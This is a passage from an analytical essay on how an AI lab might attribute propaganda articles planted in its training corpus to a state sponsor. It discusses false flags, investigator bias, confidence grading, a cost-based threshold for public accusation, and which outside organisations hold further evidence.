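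A lab may also struggle to tell a government's campaign from the work of volunteers who share its views. Suppose that 90% of the articles in a campaign run by Moscow follow Moscow's line on the war, and so do 90% of the articles by Moscow's sincere supporters. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 1, so the slant can't distinguish them, however many articles the lab reads. It can still make some other governments unlikely sponsors. Copying also makes a sponsor harder to identify, because a claim that began with a state news agency may reach the corpus through bloggers and content farms that have never dealt with the state.

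Someone may also imitate another group on purpose. Before a German election, vandals disabled hundreds of cars with expanding foam and left stickers with the slogan "Be Grüner!" and a photograph of Robert Habeck, a Green party minister. Anyone judging by the stickers would have blamed Green activists. According to T-Online, a chat between Social Design Agency employees supports prosecutors' suspicion that Russia was involved.

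Text is easier to fake than vandalism. Rid and Buchanan warn that a sophisticated attacker can plant language clues and work another country's hours, both of which investigators commonly use as evidence. The Burke Institute's promoters asked ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian, and someone else could as easily ask a model to add them. A clumsy phrase such as "Svetofor coalition" is therefore stronger evidence when it fits account data that the operators didn't expect anyone to see.

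Investigators' expectations can mislead them too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that a small group of local Shia activists carried out a cyber attack, then assume without enough evidence that Iran ordered it. Pamment and Smith found that researchers named actors in Russia far more often than those in any other country, and suggest that familiarity with Russian methods heavily skewed this result. A lab that begins with lists of known Russian sites will mostly find Russian campaigns, and may then treat the next unexplained cluster as Russian too.

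### The case for a graded judgement

Labs that always waited for a leak would almost never name a sponsor. Careful operators would benefit most, since they leave the least evidence. Rid and Buchanan therefore treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than something investigators either achieve or fail to achieve. On this view, contextual evidence can justify a public judgement if those making it state how confident they are.

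Microsoft has tried to identify the state sponsors of influence operations without secret intelligence. Its 2023 paper, *An attribution model for influence operations*, adapts Pamment and Smith's framework and relies mainly on public evidence, occasionally on the company's own data. Analysts rate their confidence in an attribution as low, moderate or high and use words such as "probably". Even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong. A low-confidence judgment generally rests on questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, which seems too little to justify publicly accusing a government.

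Contextual evidence is enough for some claims. An EU task force has collected more than 11,000 examples of disinformation that supports pro-Kremlin messages. It can assess most of that support by comparing the content with Moscow's positions, without knowing who paid for it. But when the task force calls material "Kremlin-backed", it makes a claim about the sponsor, which needs more evidence than this comparison.

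Reports also don't always include a confidence level for their attributions. Of the 59 that Pamment and Smith reviewed, eight gave a high level, two gave a medium one and none gave a low one. The rest either made no attribution or presented one as fact without a confidence level. A lab should grade each claim separately. For the Pravda network, the public evidence seems to justify high confidence that TigerWeb helped to create and run the sites, but no more than moderate confidence that it did so for the Russian state.

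How confident a lab should be before naming a state depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the state was responsible, *W* the harm of accusing it wrongly, and *S* the harm of failing to name it when it was responsible. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from an accusation and *pS* from silence, so accusing is better only if:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*)

The threshold is 90% if a wrong accusation is nine times as harmful as silence, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why different actions need different amounts of evidence. Privately sharing a suspicion with another lab does much less damage if the suspicion is wrong, so it can be worthwhile at 30% confidence.

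Publicly naming the wrong sponsor could harm a company that did nothing wrong, or people who worked for a front organisation in good faith. It would also divert attention from the real sponsor and make the lab's later findings easier to dismiss. The lab's own interests might affect its decision, since it may sell to one government and compete with companies from another. Pamment and Smith note that companies weigh access to markets and the risk of retaliatory regulation when deciding whether to name someone.

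Not naming a sponsor also has drawbacks. Palmertz (2025), in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, argues that attribution turns an ambiguous activity into a recognised threat and helps allies coordinate their response. Governments also have to identify who was responsible before they can impose sanctions. An organisation may also stay silent because of pressure rather than weak evidence. Pamment and Smith cite reports that the EU softened an account of Chinese disinformation about Covid-19 after Beijing objected.

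For a lab, though, most of the benefit of publishing its findings doesn't depend on naming the sponsor. If it publishes the domains, the dates and its reasons for connecting them, other labs can find and remove the same documents, and outsiders can check the work. Rid and Buchanan argue that releasing more detail improves defences as well as credibility. A lab can therefore set a high threshold for accusing a state and still publish what it knows about the campaign.

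### What a lab can say alone

From its own corpus and public records, a lab can say that one operator probably runs a group of sites, and sometimes which company built them. It can describe how closely the articles follow a government's line and how the documents affected its model. If a public filing discloses a client, it can report that too. For the relief-group sites, supposing that the accusation suited a government fighting a war nearby, a responsible statement might be:

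> One operator probably planted these articles. They repeat accusations that the government has also made. We have found no evidence that the government ordered or paid for them, and we can't rule out sympathisers or a private client.

A lab that also runs a chatbot may have better evidence. It could check whether any of its accounts generated the planted articles, because the prompts might reveal the operator's language, location or instructions. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts posing as Americans that the company judged had "likely originated in China", based partly on prompts in Simplified Chinese. Privacy rules and deleted logs would limit such a search, and an operator could avoid it by running an openly available model. The lab could also ask other developers to check their accounts.

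Most of the other missing evidence belongs to organisations that a lab can ask for help but can't compel:

| Who has the evidence | What they may have | What it could help establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts, registrars and advertising companies | Customer names, payments, login records | The person or company running the sites |
| Other AI labs | Accounts that generated the articles | The operators' likely location and instructions |
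| Journalists and courts | Leaked files, contracts, seized records | The client, and sometimes its instructions |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Bank transfers, intercepted messages | Funding and direction |

Hosts and registrars may refuse to identify a customer without a legal order, so the lab might have to take its evidence to the police first. An intelligence agency might confirm a sponsor without revealing how it knows. The lab could then report the agency's attribution, but shouldn't present it as its own finding.

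The lab should also ask whether the agency has independent evidence. Of the reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 26 repeated someone else's attribution and only ten added evidence to an existing attribution. If the agency repeats the lab's suspicion and the lab then cites the agency, the lab has counted the same guess twice. The lab can reduce this risk by giving the agency the domains, dates and files but not sharing its suspicion until the agency has reached its own view.
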